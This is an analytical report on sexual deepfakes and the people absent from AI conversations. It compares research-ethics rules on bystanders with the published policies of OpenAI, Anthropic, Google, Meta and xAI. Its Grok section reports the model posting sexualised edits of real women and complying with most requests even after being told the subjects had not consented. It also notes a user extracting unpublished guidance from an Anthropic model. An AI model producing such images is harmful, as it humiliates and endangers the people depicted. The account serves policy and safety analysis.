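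Earlier rulings on sexual images suggest that a law is safer from constitutional challenge when it protects a specific person. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography made without any real child, but observed that altered pictures of identifiable children affect the interests of real children. In 2020 Minnesota's supreme court upheld a ban on sharing real private sexual images, largely because sharing them harms the privacy of the people shown. A fake reveals no private fact, so the state needs a somewhat different argument for restricting fakes, such as Benn's argument about consent.

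The problem with shirtless politicians is probably one of drafting, and a better definition could fix it. Minnesota's ban also has no exception for consent, which is a harder problem. A woman who wants a nude edit of her own photograph cannot get one from a simple app, and it is difficult to say whom that protects. A legislator could answer that an app cannot tell whether the person in a photograph is the person typing, and that a user can easily lie about consent.

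The EU allows intimate material made with consent, and requires systems intended for making it to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. The regulation calls its ban a justified interference with free expression because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people who have not agreed. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had asked for limits of this kind in *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), which supported the ban but called for a precise definition of consent, protection for legitimate uses and "no inclusion of non-existent persons".

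These limits make the law easier to defend, but they also tend to exclude body donors, who are often hard to identify. A legislator could include them, while restricting little additional speech, by also requiring anyone who makes a new sexual video to get consent from the people whose recorded bodies it reuses. That rule would not affect drawings, non-sexual satire or invented people. It would cover a performer because the video reuses footage of her, so she would not have to show that a stranger could recognise her.

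## What research ethics asks about people who never enrolled

Medical researchers had to consider harm to people outside their studies long before AI. A participant in a vaccine trial can infect a partner, and a genetic study can reveal a disease that runs in the family, though neither the partner nor the relatives agreed to take part. In the US, an institutional review board, a committee usually based at a university or hospital, must approve most studies on people before they begin. The rules it applies mainly protect participants, who normally have to give informed consent. Ethicists disagree about what the board owes everyone else.

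### A father's complaint in Virginia

In the summer of 1998, a man opened an envelope from Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), where his daughter was taking part in a long-running study of twins. *Secondary subjects still need IRB consideration* (2003) reports that the questionnaire inside included questions about her parents and her twin. *Imputing Parental Genotypes Through Mendelian Imputation* reports that one question was whether her father suffered from depression. He complained to the federal office that then oversaw research on people that VCU was studying the family without its consent.

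The office found that VCU's board had not sufficiently considered whether the relatives were also research subjects. In January 2000 federal regulators suspended all of VCU's research on people, more than a thousand studies. Amber's *Case at VCU Brings Ethics To Forefront* reports that they cited administrative reasons, chiefly the board's poor records of how it monitored research. The suspension was not based on a ruling that the father was a subject. Amber also reports that the studies resumed by the end of the month, though some restrictions lasted until spring 2001.

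Many researchers thought the father did not count as a subject, since the questionnaire collected only hearsay about him. Dale Hammerschmidt, a physician who taught research ethics at the University of Minnesota, worried about where counting him would lead. If researchers study a boy with a rare disease and take DNA from his close relatives, they may learn that three of them carry the gene. Each relative might then be a "secondary subject" whose consent the researchers need.

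*Are third parties due protection* summarises a compromise that a panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed in 2001. Under it, a person does not become a research subject merely because a participant mentions them. They can become one if the researcher collects private and identifiable information about them, and the researcher should then get their consent or ask a review board to waive that requirement.

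The daughter could agree to answer questions about herself, but her agreement did not settle what VCU could record about her father. If the woman at the office asked for a sexual video with her own face in it, the performer would be in much the same position as the father.

### Who is a human subject

The main US policy on research with people is the Common Rule, which dates from 1991 and covers studies that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate. The text in University of Virginia's *Common Rule Departments and Agencies* (2023) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator either gets information or biological samples through interaction or intervention and then uses them, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates "identifiable private information" or identifiable samples. The second condition applies even if the investigator never meets the person.

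Information is private if it concerns behaviour that someone could reasonably expect nobody to observe or record. It is also private if they provided it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could readily find out. Information about the father's depression, if he had it, would probably be both private and identifiable.

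The two women in the video might meet neither part of the definition of a human subject. Suppose a federally funded team makes the same video to test software that detects fakes, using the woman's profile picture and the performer's released scene. The team contacts neither woman, and both sources are already public. The invented sex scene contains no facts about the woman's sex life, which weakens any argument that the team is generating private information. A board could therefore conclude that the study has no human subjects. Under the GDPR, however, a public photograph of an identifiable person is still personal data.

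Ethics review can similarly miss people whom a participant records by accident. A participant may wear a camera, microphone or location tracker that picks up information about people nearby. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* calls these people "by-catch" and says they are not human subjects, so a board may never consider their rights. One Latino participant worried that a tracker could create legal trouble for undocumented people travelling with the wearer.

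### Effects that a board may not weigh

A review board must check that the risks to subjects are reasonable given any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. But under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation's example is an effect on public policy.

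PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* applies this instruction to a 2017 study whose authors said they had developed an algorithm that could recognise sexual orientation from a face. They had trained it on social media pictures of openly gay people. Critics feared that a repressive government could use such software to find gay people, but the instruction tells a board to leave aside that kind of later use.

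SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, reads the instruction more narrowly. Its *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) distinguishes harms by "causal proximity", meaning how directly they follow from the research. Its example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with criminal records. A board should consider the risk that the study could directly stigmatise these families. The results might also persuade a government to put such families under surveillance, but this is too speculative for a board to weigh.

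The instruction would give an AI company no reason to ignore the woman at the office, because it concerns what people later do with scientific knowledge, and the video itself humiliates her. The harm to her sister is less direct, since the man has to post the video and somebody has to forward it. But SACHRP also wants boards to consider the sexual partners of people in HIV prevention trials, who may catch the virus because a participant overestimates the protection and takes more risks. That harm also depends on another person's choice, and the researcher can foresee it.

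SACHRP would exclude some serious harms in deepfake cases. It treats the stigma from a study of suicides as direct, but a life insurer's later refusal to cover the families as remote. By the same reasoning, a company could count a woman's humiliation over a sexual deepfake but leave out the loss of her job. That would be too strict, because losing work is a familiar and predictable result of such a fake.

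### Who should protect bystanders

The US government has compensated people harmed by a study in which they were never enrolled. In the Tuskegee study, federal researchers left men's syphilis untreated to see how the disease developed. From 1975, the government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis as a result.

Jonathan Kimmelman, an ethicist at McGill University, began to study people who never enrolled in a study because patients in gene therapy trials can shed modified viruses. OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the record of a federal workshop, reports that he defines bystander risk as the prospect that research activities will directly harm identifiable individuals or groups other than research subjects. The definition excludes harm from the resulting knowledge.

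Kimmelman argues that the usual reasons for protecting participants also apply to bystanders. Researchers expose them to risk without asking, can injure them, and may place the burden on people who are already disadvantaged. He also thinks the public will lose confidence in research that neglects them. He would have review boards ask whether a study puts bystanders at risk and whether somebody else is already managing that risk. If nobody is, the board should make sure the researcher has a good enough plan. He chooses review boards because no other established body seems able to do the job.

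The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, agrees that people who never enrolled need protection but thinks review boards are the wrong bodies to provide it. He describes a proposal at the University of Wisconsin to give a dying patient a monkey's liver until a human one became available. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might have introduced a new infectious disease into the human population. Once the board was assured that others knew about this wider danger, it considered only the patient.

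Hausman defends that decision. He argues that the amount of danger scientists may impose on the public is partly a question of policy, and local boards have no way to agree on a policy. Research on plants or nanotechnology can also endanger bystanders, but boards review only research on people. A board that protects bystanders may protect participants less well. Bystanders usually cannot consent and get nothing in return, so they need different and probably stricter standards, which board members might fail to apply. At the 2021 workshop he still had these doubts, but he asked what other institution could protect bystanders.

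A third proposal came from a plan to infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to help develop a vaccine. Seema Shah chaired an expert panel that advised NIH on the plan. Volunteers might have infected sexual partners, fetuses or, through mosquitoes, people they had never met, and nobody knew how long they would remain infectious. *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018) reports the panel's conclusion that the trial was not valuable enough to justify going ahead at that time.

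Shah told her university's news service that "no one is on the hook" for bystanders. According to UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, she and her co-authors want the agencies that fund research to take the lead by watching for studies that pose a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, or that combine a contentious risk with uncertain social value. A small group from a national pool of reviewers would then publish an opinion on each such study. The proposal meets Hausman's objection that local boards cannot coordinate, and ordinary studies would need no extra review.

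The three positions differ more about who should protect bystanders than about whether anyone should. In 2022 SACHRP took a position closer to Kimmelman's. Its non-binding advice was that boards should minimise risks to people outside the study, but only risks greater than those of daily life, and should rely on specialists such as radiation safety committees where they exist.

People also disagree about how much risk a bystander should have to bear. The Zika panel wanted it near zero. Holly Fernandez Lynch, who served on the panel, later pointed out that this gives bystanders more protection than participants whose consent a board has waived. She suggested holding both groups to the same limit, the ordinary risks of daily life. She also considered the standard in negligence law, which would allow larger risks if it was reasonable to impose them.

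### When a board waives consent

Researchers who cannot ask everyone for consent may still be able to proceed under a waiver. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) lists three main conditions. The research must pose no more than minimal risk to the subjects, the waiver must not adversely affect their rights and welfare, and the research must be impracticable without the waiver. An older version of the rule, in Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure*, adds that researchers should give people relevant information afterwards where appropriate. The current rule keeps this condition and also requires researchers who use identifiable information to show that they need it in that form.

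These conditions replace the subject's own decision with a limit on risk and a judgement by people with no stake in the study. Hammerschmidt's university had left its consent waivers implied until the Virginia case, after which it began recording a formal finding for each one.

Sometimes researchers can qualify for a waiver by changing the study. In the 1980s, a team wanted to know whether bone marrow patients did better with blood from donors who had never had cytomegalovirus, a common infection. The trial would have used up nearly all such blood in the area, putting every other patient who needed a transfusion at risk. The team could not realistically ask all of them, so it moved the study to communities where the virus was rare and safe blood was plentiful.

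A waiver can also cover many of the strangers who appear in AI images. Suppose a user asks a model to brighten a holiday photograph with a dozen people in the background. Some of them may be recognisable, but the edit does not harm them or affect their rights, and it would be impossible if the user had to find them all. The model can therefore consider each person separately without refusing whenever somebody has not consented.

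The performer's case fails all three main conditions for waiving consent. A sexual face swap can bring her distress and harassment well beyond the risks of daily life. It overrides her right to decide what people do with footage of her body. It could also practicably be made without her, because the model can invent a body. An AI company may truthfully say that it cannot contact her, but that alone would not get a researcher a waiver.

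### Running the face swap through the Menlo procedure

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts research ethics to the study of computer systems. Someone who investigates a network of hijacked computers may never deal with a human subject, but a mistake could damage thousands of people's computers. The Menlo Report therefore recommends starting with a stakeholder analysis, which covers anyone the work could affect. In outline, researchers list these people, assess the likely harms and benefits to each, change the plan to reduce the harms, and justify any remaining risk. They should also prepare to deal with any harm that occurs.

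For the man's video, the list includes the man, the woman, the performer, the sister and other viewers. The man gets a video he enjoys. The woman will very likely be seriously harmed if he posts it. The performer certainly did not consent, though it is harder to predict how much she would suffer or whether she would find out. The sister might be badly distressed. Most other viewers risk little beyond a false belief.

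The third step is the most useful here because it shows whom each change would help. A generated body would remove the performer from the video but not help the woman, while an invented face would remove only the woman. A clear label might prevent viewers from being deceived, but the sister would still see a humiliating picture of someone she loves. If the man insists on his colleague's face, the model should refuse, because no change makes the video acceptable and his enjoyment cannot justify the remaining harm.

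If a woman asks for a video of herself, the main problem is that the performer whose body would appear in it hasn't consented. The system can solve this by generating a body instead of refusing the request. The user might still be someone else pretending to be her, and a procedure that considers each affected person separately would need a way to handle that doubt.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

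A review board can spend weeks on one study. It has a written protocol and knows the investigator's name and employer. Before approving the transplant, the Wisconsin board could ask who was dealing with the risk of a new disease. A model may have only a sentence or two from a user whose identity it cannot check and who expects an answer within seconds.

A board can also act after it has approved a study. Researchers must report unexpected problems that involve risks to "subjects or others", and the board can suspend the work. In trials that interrupt HIV treatment, staff exclude volunteers who are likely to ignore instructions, test participants often, and restart the drugs if someone may endanger a partner. A model usually gets no report of what the man did with his video and will probably have no later chance to intervene, so it has to give more weight to what he might do.

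Ethics board members also presume that scientific knowledge is worth having, and they weigh the risks of research against the importance of that knowledge. Some AI outputs have comparable public value, such as a documentary that disguises persecuted witnesses, but a private sexual video of a colleague has none.

Cynthia Dunn, a consultant who had worked for a large commercial review board, said that the same board could reach different decisions about secondary subjects on different days. The regulations contained no firm rule for these decisions.

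The people who write a company's refusal policy can work as a board does more easily than the model can. They have weeks to run a stakeholder analysis for a whole type of request before anyone makes one, and they can consult the people affected. James Lavery, who studies the ethics of global health research, told the 2021 workshop that researchers often discover who has something at stake only by talking to people. A policy team that spoke to performers would probably have heard about body donors long before a model received the man's request.

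One of Hausman's objections to review boards is weaker in this setting, since a company can apply one policy to every request its model receives. His objection that people whom researchers put at risk should have some say in the rules, through institutions that represent them, is stronger. Performers can at least vote for the legislators who write intimate-image laws, but not on a company's refusal policy.

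## What AI companies' published rules say about absent people, and what their models do

AI companies often publish part of their refusal policies, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all have public rules that bear on people outside the conversation. These rules cover the woman at the office fairly well, but hardly any of the wording seems to have been written with the performer in mind. They also describe how a company wants its models and customers to behave, which can differ a great deal from how they actually behave.

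### Who can give instructions under OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave in a public document called the *Model Spec*. The 27 October 2025 version treats a conversation as a list of messages, each with one of five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. The other two roles are for the model's replies and the output of software tools. There is no role for a person the conversation is about.

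The roles determine whose instructions the model follows. "Root" rules in the Spec come first, and nobody in the conversation can override them. Below them are system, developer and user instructions, in that order, and then guidelines that context alone can override. Quoted text, images, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default.

Suppose the woman at the office has written across her profile picture that nobody may edit it. When the man uploads the picture, OpenAI's rules require the model to treat her words as information, not as an instruction, because they are inside an image. OpenAI has a good reason for this rule, which stops commands hidden in web pages and documents from taking over the model. The model can still take her words as evidence that she doesn't consent, but of the two, only the man can give it instructions.

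Absent people appear elsewhere in the Spec. When the model interprets an instruction, it should consider the likely goals and preferences of everyone with a stake in it, including third parties as well as users, developers and OpenAI. When it carries out a task, it should choose methods that cause little disruption to users or non-users. OpenAI also says it aims to prevent serious harm to "users or others". Its high-level commitment on privacy is narrower because it concerns individuals "in their interactions with AI", which, read literally, leaves out someone who has never used a chatbot.

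The model can't act on its own initiative to help the absent person. OpenAI forbids it to enforce law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing. If a user describes trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never send the message itself. It can therefore refuse to make the man's video but can't warn the woman that he asked. OpenAI separately monitors for misuse and, after human review, may refer a case to the police if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. Most requests for sexual deepfakes would probably not qualify.

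These limits are sensible, because a model that contacted strangers whenever it suspected something would often be wrong and would intrude on people's lives. But they make refusal more important, since it is almost the only way the model can protect her.

### Private information and the alumni directory

Under the privacy rule, which is a root rule, the model must not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is online. What counts as private depends on context, so the model can give a user the office phone number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal one. If a user asks for the home addresses, Social Security numbers and credit card details of every employee of a company called Acme, the model should decline and suggest another way to contact them.

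The answer changes when the user already has the information. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads an alumni directory as a PDF and asks for a spreadsheet containing only each person's name, class year and phone number. OpenAI approves of making the spreadsheet and labels a refusal as a violation of the Spec.

This follows from an exception for transforming material that the user supplies. The model may translate, summarise, classify or reformat such material even if it contains something the model would not have provided itself. OpenAI argues that this adds little risk because the user already has the content, and that simpler software could often do the same job. The exception also lets moderators use the model to classify abusive material. The model should assume that the user has the rights and permissions to provide the content, because OpenAI's terms of use forbid violating other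 people's rights. OpenAI acknowledges that the model often lacks the context to judge this, and relies partly on other measures, such as monitoring and blocking requests, to deal with misuse.

An alumni directory might list thousands of people, none of whom took part in the conversation. Most users who want it in a spreadsheet are probably organising a reunion or updating a mailing list, and refusing would not hide any phone numbers from them. The model does add something, though, because a spreadsheet is easier to load into an automatic dialler than a PDF. OpenAI's answer does not depend on how many people are listed.

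The assumption about permission also contrasts with the *Russmedia* ruling, in which the EU's Court of Justice told an online marketplace to verify that an advertiser was the person concerned or had her explicit consent. OpenAI itself trusts the user less in another example, in which a user who describes himself as a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model may give him general arguments but may not tailor them to him. OpenAI explains that anyone could otherwise get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

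The same reasoning applies to photographs, since anybody who has a woman's picture can upload it and claim to be her. OpenAI guards against impersonation in the voting example but assumes there is none in uploads, presumably because nearly all uploads are harmless. That may be the right policy for a directory or a holiday snapshot, but it is a poor one for anything sexual.

### The "hard line" on sexual deepfakes

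OpenAI sorts disallowed content into three groups. The model must never produce prohibited content, which consists only of sexual material involving minors. It may handle restricted content, such as dangerous instructions and sensitive personal data, only when the user has supplied it. Sensitive content includes erotica, extreme gore and depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activity. The model may produce it in appropriate contexts, such as science, history, news or art.

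A sexual deepfake of an adult falls under the rule on erotica, in the least strict of the three groups. The rule is system-level, so OpenAI can vary it between products, but developers and users can't switch it off. In a comment about a possible mode for adults, OpenAI writes that it is exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate settings while drawing a "hard line" against uses such as sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

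The comment is clear in its intent and would certainly cover the woman at the office, but it doesn't define a deepfake or specify whose consent is missing. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI would count a reverse swap, which uses an invented face, as a deepfake. In a mode that allowed erotica, whether the comment protected the performer at all would depend on that definition.

The exception for transforming a user's own files should not cover the man's request, though he might argue that everything in the video would come from the photograph and scene he uploaded. The exception covers limited operations such as translation and formatting. OpenAI justifies it by saying that the user already has the content, but the man doesn't have a video of his colleague having sex until the model makes one.

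That answer works less well for the performer, because the man already has a sexual recording of her and she objects to the new use. A root rule in the Spec requires the model to respect creators and their intellectual property. This might cover the scene, but it helps her only if she owns the copyright. Another rule requires the model to comply with applicable law. Where the law protects only people whom a viewer can recognise, that rule gives an unrecognisable performer no extra protection.

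OpenAI's separate usage policies, which bind its customers, are broader in one respect because they ban non-consensual intimate content without specifying whether the face or the body must belong to the person who hasn't consented. They also ban using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about whether it is authentic, which gives viewers some protection.

People whom a user only writes about get less protection. The rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals is a user-level default, so a user can override it by explicitly asking for insults about a slow-typing coworker. The model must still refuse to demean people for characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for new taunts for a gay schoolmate. The model declines to attack the boy's identity and offers to think of playful jokes instead, though the boy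 would probably see little difference if they came from the same bully.

### Why the model may not question the user

The Spec also limits what the model can ask. If the user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the request, the model should usually assume good intentions and comply. OpenAI adds that the model should never ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. For example, if a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of a given radius, the model should answer the geometry question without asking whether they plan to build one, but it should refuse if they say they are building it.

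There is a reasonable case for not asking users whether they have permission. Honest users would resent having to explain themselves, and dishonest users can lie. Suppose 100 users each upload a photograph of a friend, and 10 of them don't have the friend's permission. If the model asks and all 100 say they have permission, 10 of them still don't, so asking achieved nothing.

But questions can also deter people. If five of the 10 without permission gave up when asked, five of the remaining 95 users would lack it, or about 5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have published good ones. A company could measure the effect by asking some users and not others, then comparing later complaints, although friends who never found out wouldn't complain.

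A company could keep the ban on questioning users' motives and still let the model ask whether the person in a picture has agreed, because that person's permission is separate from the user's intent. But the instruction to assume that users have the necessary rights discourages the model from asking. For realistic intimate images, a user's typed "yes" would hardly meet the EU's requirement for reliable proof of consent.

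None of this affects the man's original request, which the model should refuse without asking anything. It matters for milder requests, such as a joke voice message from a friend or a picture of a neighbour in fancy dress, where the model effectively takes the user's word unless he reveals a bad motive. Asking about motive also wouldn't uncover a body donor, because the man could truthfully answer that he wanted a birthday present for his wife, with her full agreement, and never mention that the scene showed someone else.

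### What changed in the 2026 revisions

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18, including refusing to join sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with them. The 18 August 2026 revision clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes list no change to the privacy rule or the treatment of sexual deepfakes in either revision, though they mention other minor edits.

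A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. This wording is a modest improvement for absent people, who can be affected by an output without being users.

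Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the red-line principles had not changed from the previous version and that the order of authority was essentially the same. OpenAI now justifies root rules more by the risk of exposing private personal information and breaking the law, and less by the risk of physical harm. The new emphasis suits the kind of harm a deepfake causes, although Mowshowitz thinks the change is bad overall.

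OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. The October 2025 version of the rule included the instruction to avoid disrupting non-users. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but cites an assessment from Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already authorise. The rule mainly covers agents that send emails or delete files, so it probably has little effect on image requests.

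Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The Spec's treatment of absent people has this weakness. A man's request for a sexual video of his colleague is an easy case. The Spec would be more useful with an example in which a woman wants her own face on a performer's body, because the model would have to consider the performer without being prompted by the user.

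Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes. Performers could respond, which would give them more say than most research bystanders get, though not a vote.

### Anthropic's breadth factor

Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026 that relies more on judgement than on rules. Claude takes instructions from its "principals", who are Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and users. Claude should also care about the wellbeing of other people in a conversation, such as the other party in a negotiation it is translating, but not take orders from them. For people outside the conversation, Anthropic compares Claude to a building contractor, who gives clients what they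 want but doesn't violate the safety codes that protect others.

The constitution lists factors for Claude to weigh when a request could cause harm. They include how likely the harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, and how many people it would affect. Claude should also consider how much its help adds beyond what is already available, how directly it would contribute to the harm, whether the risk falls only on people who have consented to it, and whether the conversation shows harmful intent.

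Nearly all of these factors count heavily against the man's video. It is likely to hurt the woman, copies may circulate for years, the model would make it directly, and neither woman has agreed. The number of people affected counts against it least. Even including the performer and the sister, only three people have an obvious complaint, far fewer than the audience for a false election story.

A draft of this guidance, which a user extracted from one of Anthropic's models in late 2025, more explicitly described wide-scale societal harms as generally worse than contained ones. On that scale, a video that seriously wrongs three people would count as contained. The published constitution just mentions how many individuals are affected, and discusses damage to society's institutions and to people's ability to think for themselves in a separate part. It is therefore more natural to read the breadth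 factor as a count of individuals and leave social harm to that other part.

Under that reading, a count of three could mean three women whose bodies appear in sexual videos or three viewers who were briefly fooled, so the two cases have to be distinguished by severity. It is also unclear whether "affected" includes someone the man wrongs without her ever finding out. If the performer never learns of the video and loses nothing by it, a model could leave her out of the count, even though Benn would say she has a claim.

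The consent factor, which is whether the risk falls only on people who have consented to it, gives the performer more protection. If the woman at the office asks for the video herself, she has accepted the risk, but the performer has not. One person who hasn't consented is enough to change the answer, however many others have, whereas one more person barely changes a count.

Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine the whole range of people who might send the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. This is useful when a requester's motives are unknown, and it increases the number of absent people to count. If 1,000 men ask for face swaps of women they know, there may be about 1,000 face donors but far fewer body donors, because many would probably choose the same popular scenes. A single performer could then appear in hundreds of the videos.

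Only one of the constitution's seven absolute prohibitions concerns sexual images. It forbids Claude to generate child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's prohibited group includes a similar rule. The constitution leaves sexual fakes of adults to Claude's judgement and to Anthropic's usage policy, which bans sexually explicit content in general.

### How Google, Meta and xAI word their rules

Google's generative AI policy bans content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery and content made for pornography or sexual gratification. It also bans impersonating someone, living or dead, without disclosure and in order to deceive. The impersonation ban can protect a dead performer's name, which the GDPR would not. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where a substantial public benefit outweighs the harm. A documentary that disguised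 persecuted witnesses could qualify.

Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models forbids impersonating another person without consent, authorisation or a legal right, and generating private or sensitive information about people without the right to do so. Anyone can download a Llama model and run it on their own computer, where Meta can't see their requests, so the policy works largely as a contract.

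Meta also has rules for pictures that users post on Facebook and Instagram. In July 2024 its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered two explicit AI images of female public figures, one from India and one from the United States. Meta had a rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop", and the Board recommended replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and "photoshop" with a broader term. The first change matters for counting people because it would replace a judgment about a picture's tone with the question of whose consent it needed.

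xAI's acceptable use policy forbade "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". This is simple and doesn't even depend on consent. However, a performer whose face has gone and who has no distinctive marks may not appear in the video as a likeness.

| Company | Relevant ban | Would it cover the body donor? | Does it cover deceived viewers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | Non-consensual intimate content; confusing use of a likeness | Probably | Partly |
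| Google | Non-consensual intimate imagery; deceptive impersonation | Probably | Yes, if the user means to deceive |
| Meta, Llama policy | Impersonation without consent | Probably not | Partly |
| xAI | Pornographic likenesses | Only if recognisable | Not under this ban |

These answers are inferences from short phrases, and the companies don't appear to have published decisions about body donors that would test them. The broad phrase "non-consensual intimate imagery" helps a performer most, though the people who chose it were probably thinking about faces.

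### The Grok undressing episode

In late December 2025, users of X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to show the women in bikinis or less. Grok often complied and posted the altered picture publicly beneath the original. The woman was absent when Grok made the picture, but she and her followers could soon find it in the replies to her post.

X restricted the public feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs to put real people in revealing clothing. By then regulators in several countries were investigating.

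The written ban on pornographic likenesses was in force throughout. A company could argue that a bikini picture isn't pornographic, which would put many of the images outside the ban, though not the most explicit. In its published instructions, xAI also told Grok to assume good intent and not assume the worst without evidence. OpenAI has a similar instruction to assume best intentions, so the instruction alone can't explain what Grok did. It becomes dangerous when the model has no firmer rule for the obvious cases.

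The best-known count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted from 29 December to 8 January. About 65% of the sample were sexualised, which gives an estimate of 3 million over the 11 days, or 190 a minute. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on roughly 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could easily move it to anywhere between 19,000 and 28,000.

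CCDH's definition of a sexualised image included realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. CCDH didn't examine the prompts, so it couldn't tell how many images were edits of real people who hadn't agreed. Some may have shown invented people, and some users may have uploaded pictures of themselves. The 3 million images therefore can't be read as a count of non-consensual images, let alone of victims.

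The New York Times gave a lower estimate, finding that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics, a European research group, had earlier examined about 20,000 images from the last week of December. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. These results differ in their dates, definitions and methods, but they all indicate abuse on a very large scale.

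None of these figures include body donors, which is correct for most edits because a "nudify" edit has no body donor. The figures also omit viewers, which is a more serious omission. The pictures were in public replies, and one beneath a celebrity's post could have reached far more people than one beneath a student's.

A Reuters test shows more about how Grok treated absent people. Nine reporters uploaded ordinary clothed photographs of themselves and one another, asked for sexualised versions, and told Grok that the people shown hadn't consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In 17 of those cases, the reporters had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests.

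These are percentages of prompts, and since nine reporters used 98 prompts, the same few faces must have appeared many times. The results also can't show how often ordinary users succeeded. But Grok complied even when the user had said there was no consent, so it can't be excused as having been misled. A policy of asking users about consent would have achieved nothing here without another rule requiring the model to act on the answer.

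### Testing models against their own rules

In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues checked models against their developers' published specifications more systematically. They split the specifications into more than 100 statements about behaviour, used software to write prompts testing each statement, and had other models judge whether the tested models' answers complied.

Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers. Their main test uses a developer's own models as judges. If OpenAI publishes a rule, for example, one of its models answers a prompt about the rule and another grades whether the answer complies. This is a low bar, because a company's models should at least satisfy the company's own judge. They found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

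SpecEval counts answers, so an answer that exposes 50 strangers' addresses would count as one failure, the same as an answer that exposes one. It also tests only what the specification covers, so if a company never wrote a statement about body donors, a model that ignores them can get a perfect score. Under the October 2025 Spec, a model that refused to extract the phone numbers from the alumni directory would even lose marks. High compliance is good evidence that a company can make its models follow its rules, but not that the rules include the right people.

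The judges may also share the mistakes of the models they judge. If both assume that only the user matters, they will agree with each other. Human judges could catch some of these errors, especially if some of them had been targets of deepfakes.

### Models made to depict one person

Rules for chatbots don't apply to people who download an image model and adapt it themselves. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute searched two large model-sharing websites, Hugging Face and Civitai, for image models adapted to produce pictures of a particular real person. From the file descriptions, they identified almost 35,000, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Most were on Civitai, and 96% targeted women.

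The models depicted people ranging from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the descriptions suggested that the model was for making intimate images without consent, which the hosting sites' terms already forbade. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment companies. 404 Media found that users had moved thousands of them to Hugging Face after the ban.

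The 35,000 figure is the number of models, and several may depict the same celebrity, so fewer than 35,000 people could be involved. The 15 million figure is the number of downloads, an average of about 430 per model. One user may download many models and may use each one many times, once or never, so the number of images can't be worked out from either figure. A model saved on a private computer can still produce images long after the website has removed it.

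The study was possible because it is obvious whose face each of these models uses, and the file's description often names that person. A search of descriptions wouldn't find the performers whose recordings were used to train the underlying model to generate naked bodies. It also couldn't find viewers, because the study examined no images.

### From images to people

The published figures use different units, so it would be a mistake to compare or add them as though they all measured victims.

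| Source | What it counts | Result | Body donors | Viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, Grok | Images | About 3 million sexualised | Not counted | Not counted |
| New York Times, Grok | Images | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women | Not counted | Not counted |
| Reuters, Grok | Prompts | 45 of 55, then 29 of 43 | None | None outside the test |
| SpecEval | Answers to test prompts | Compliance gaps of up to 20% | Only if a rule mentions them | Only if a rule mentions them |
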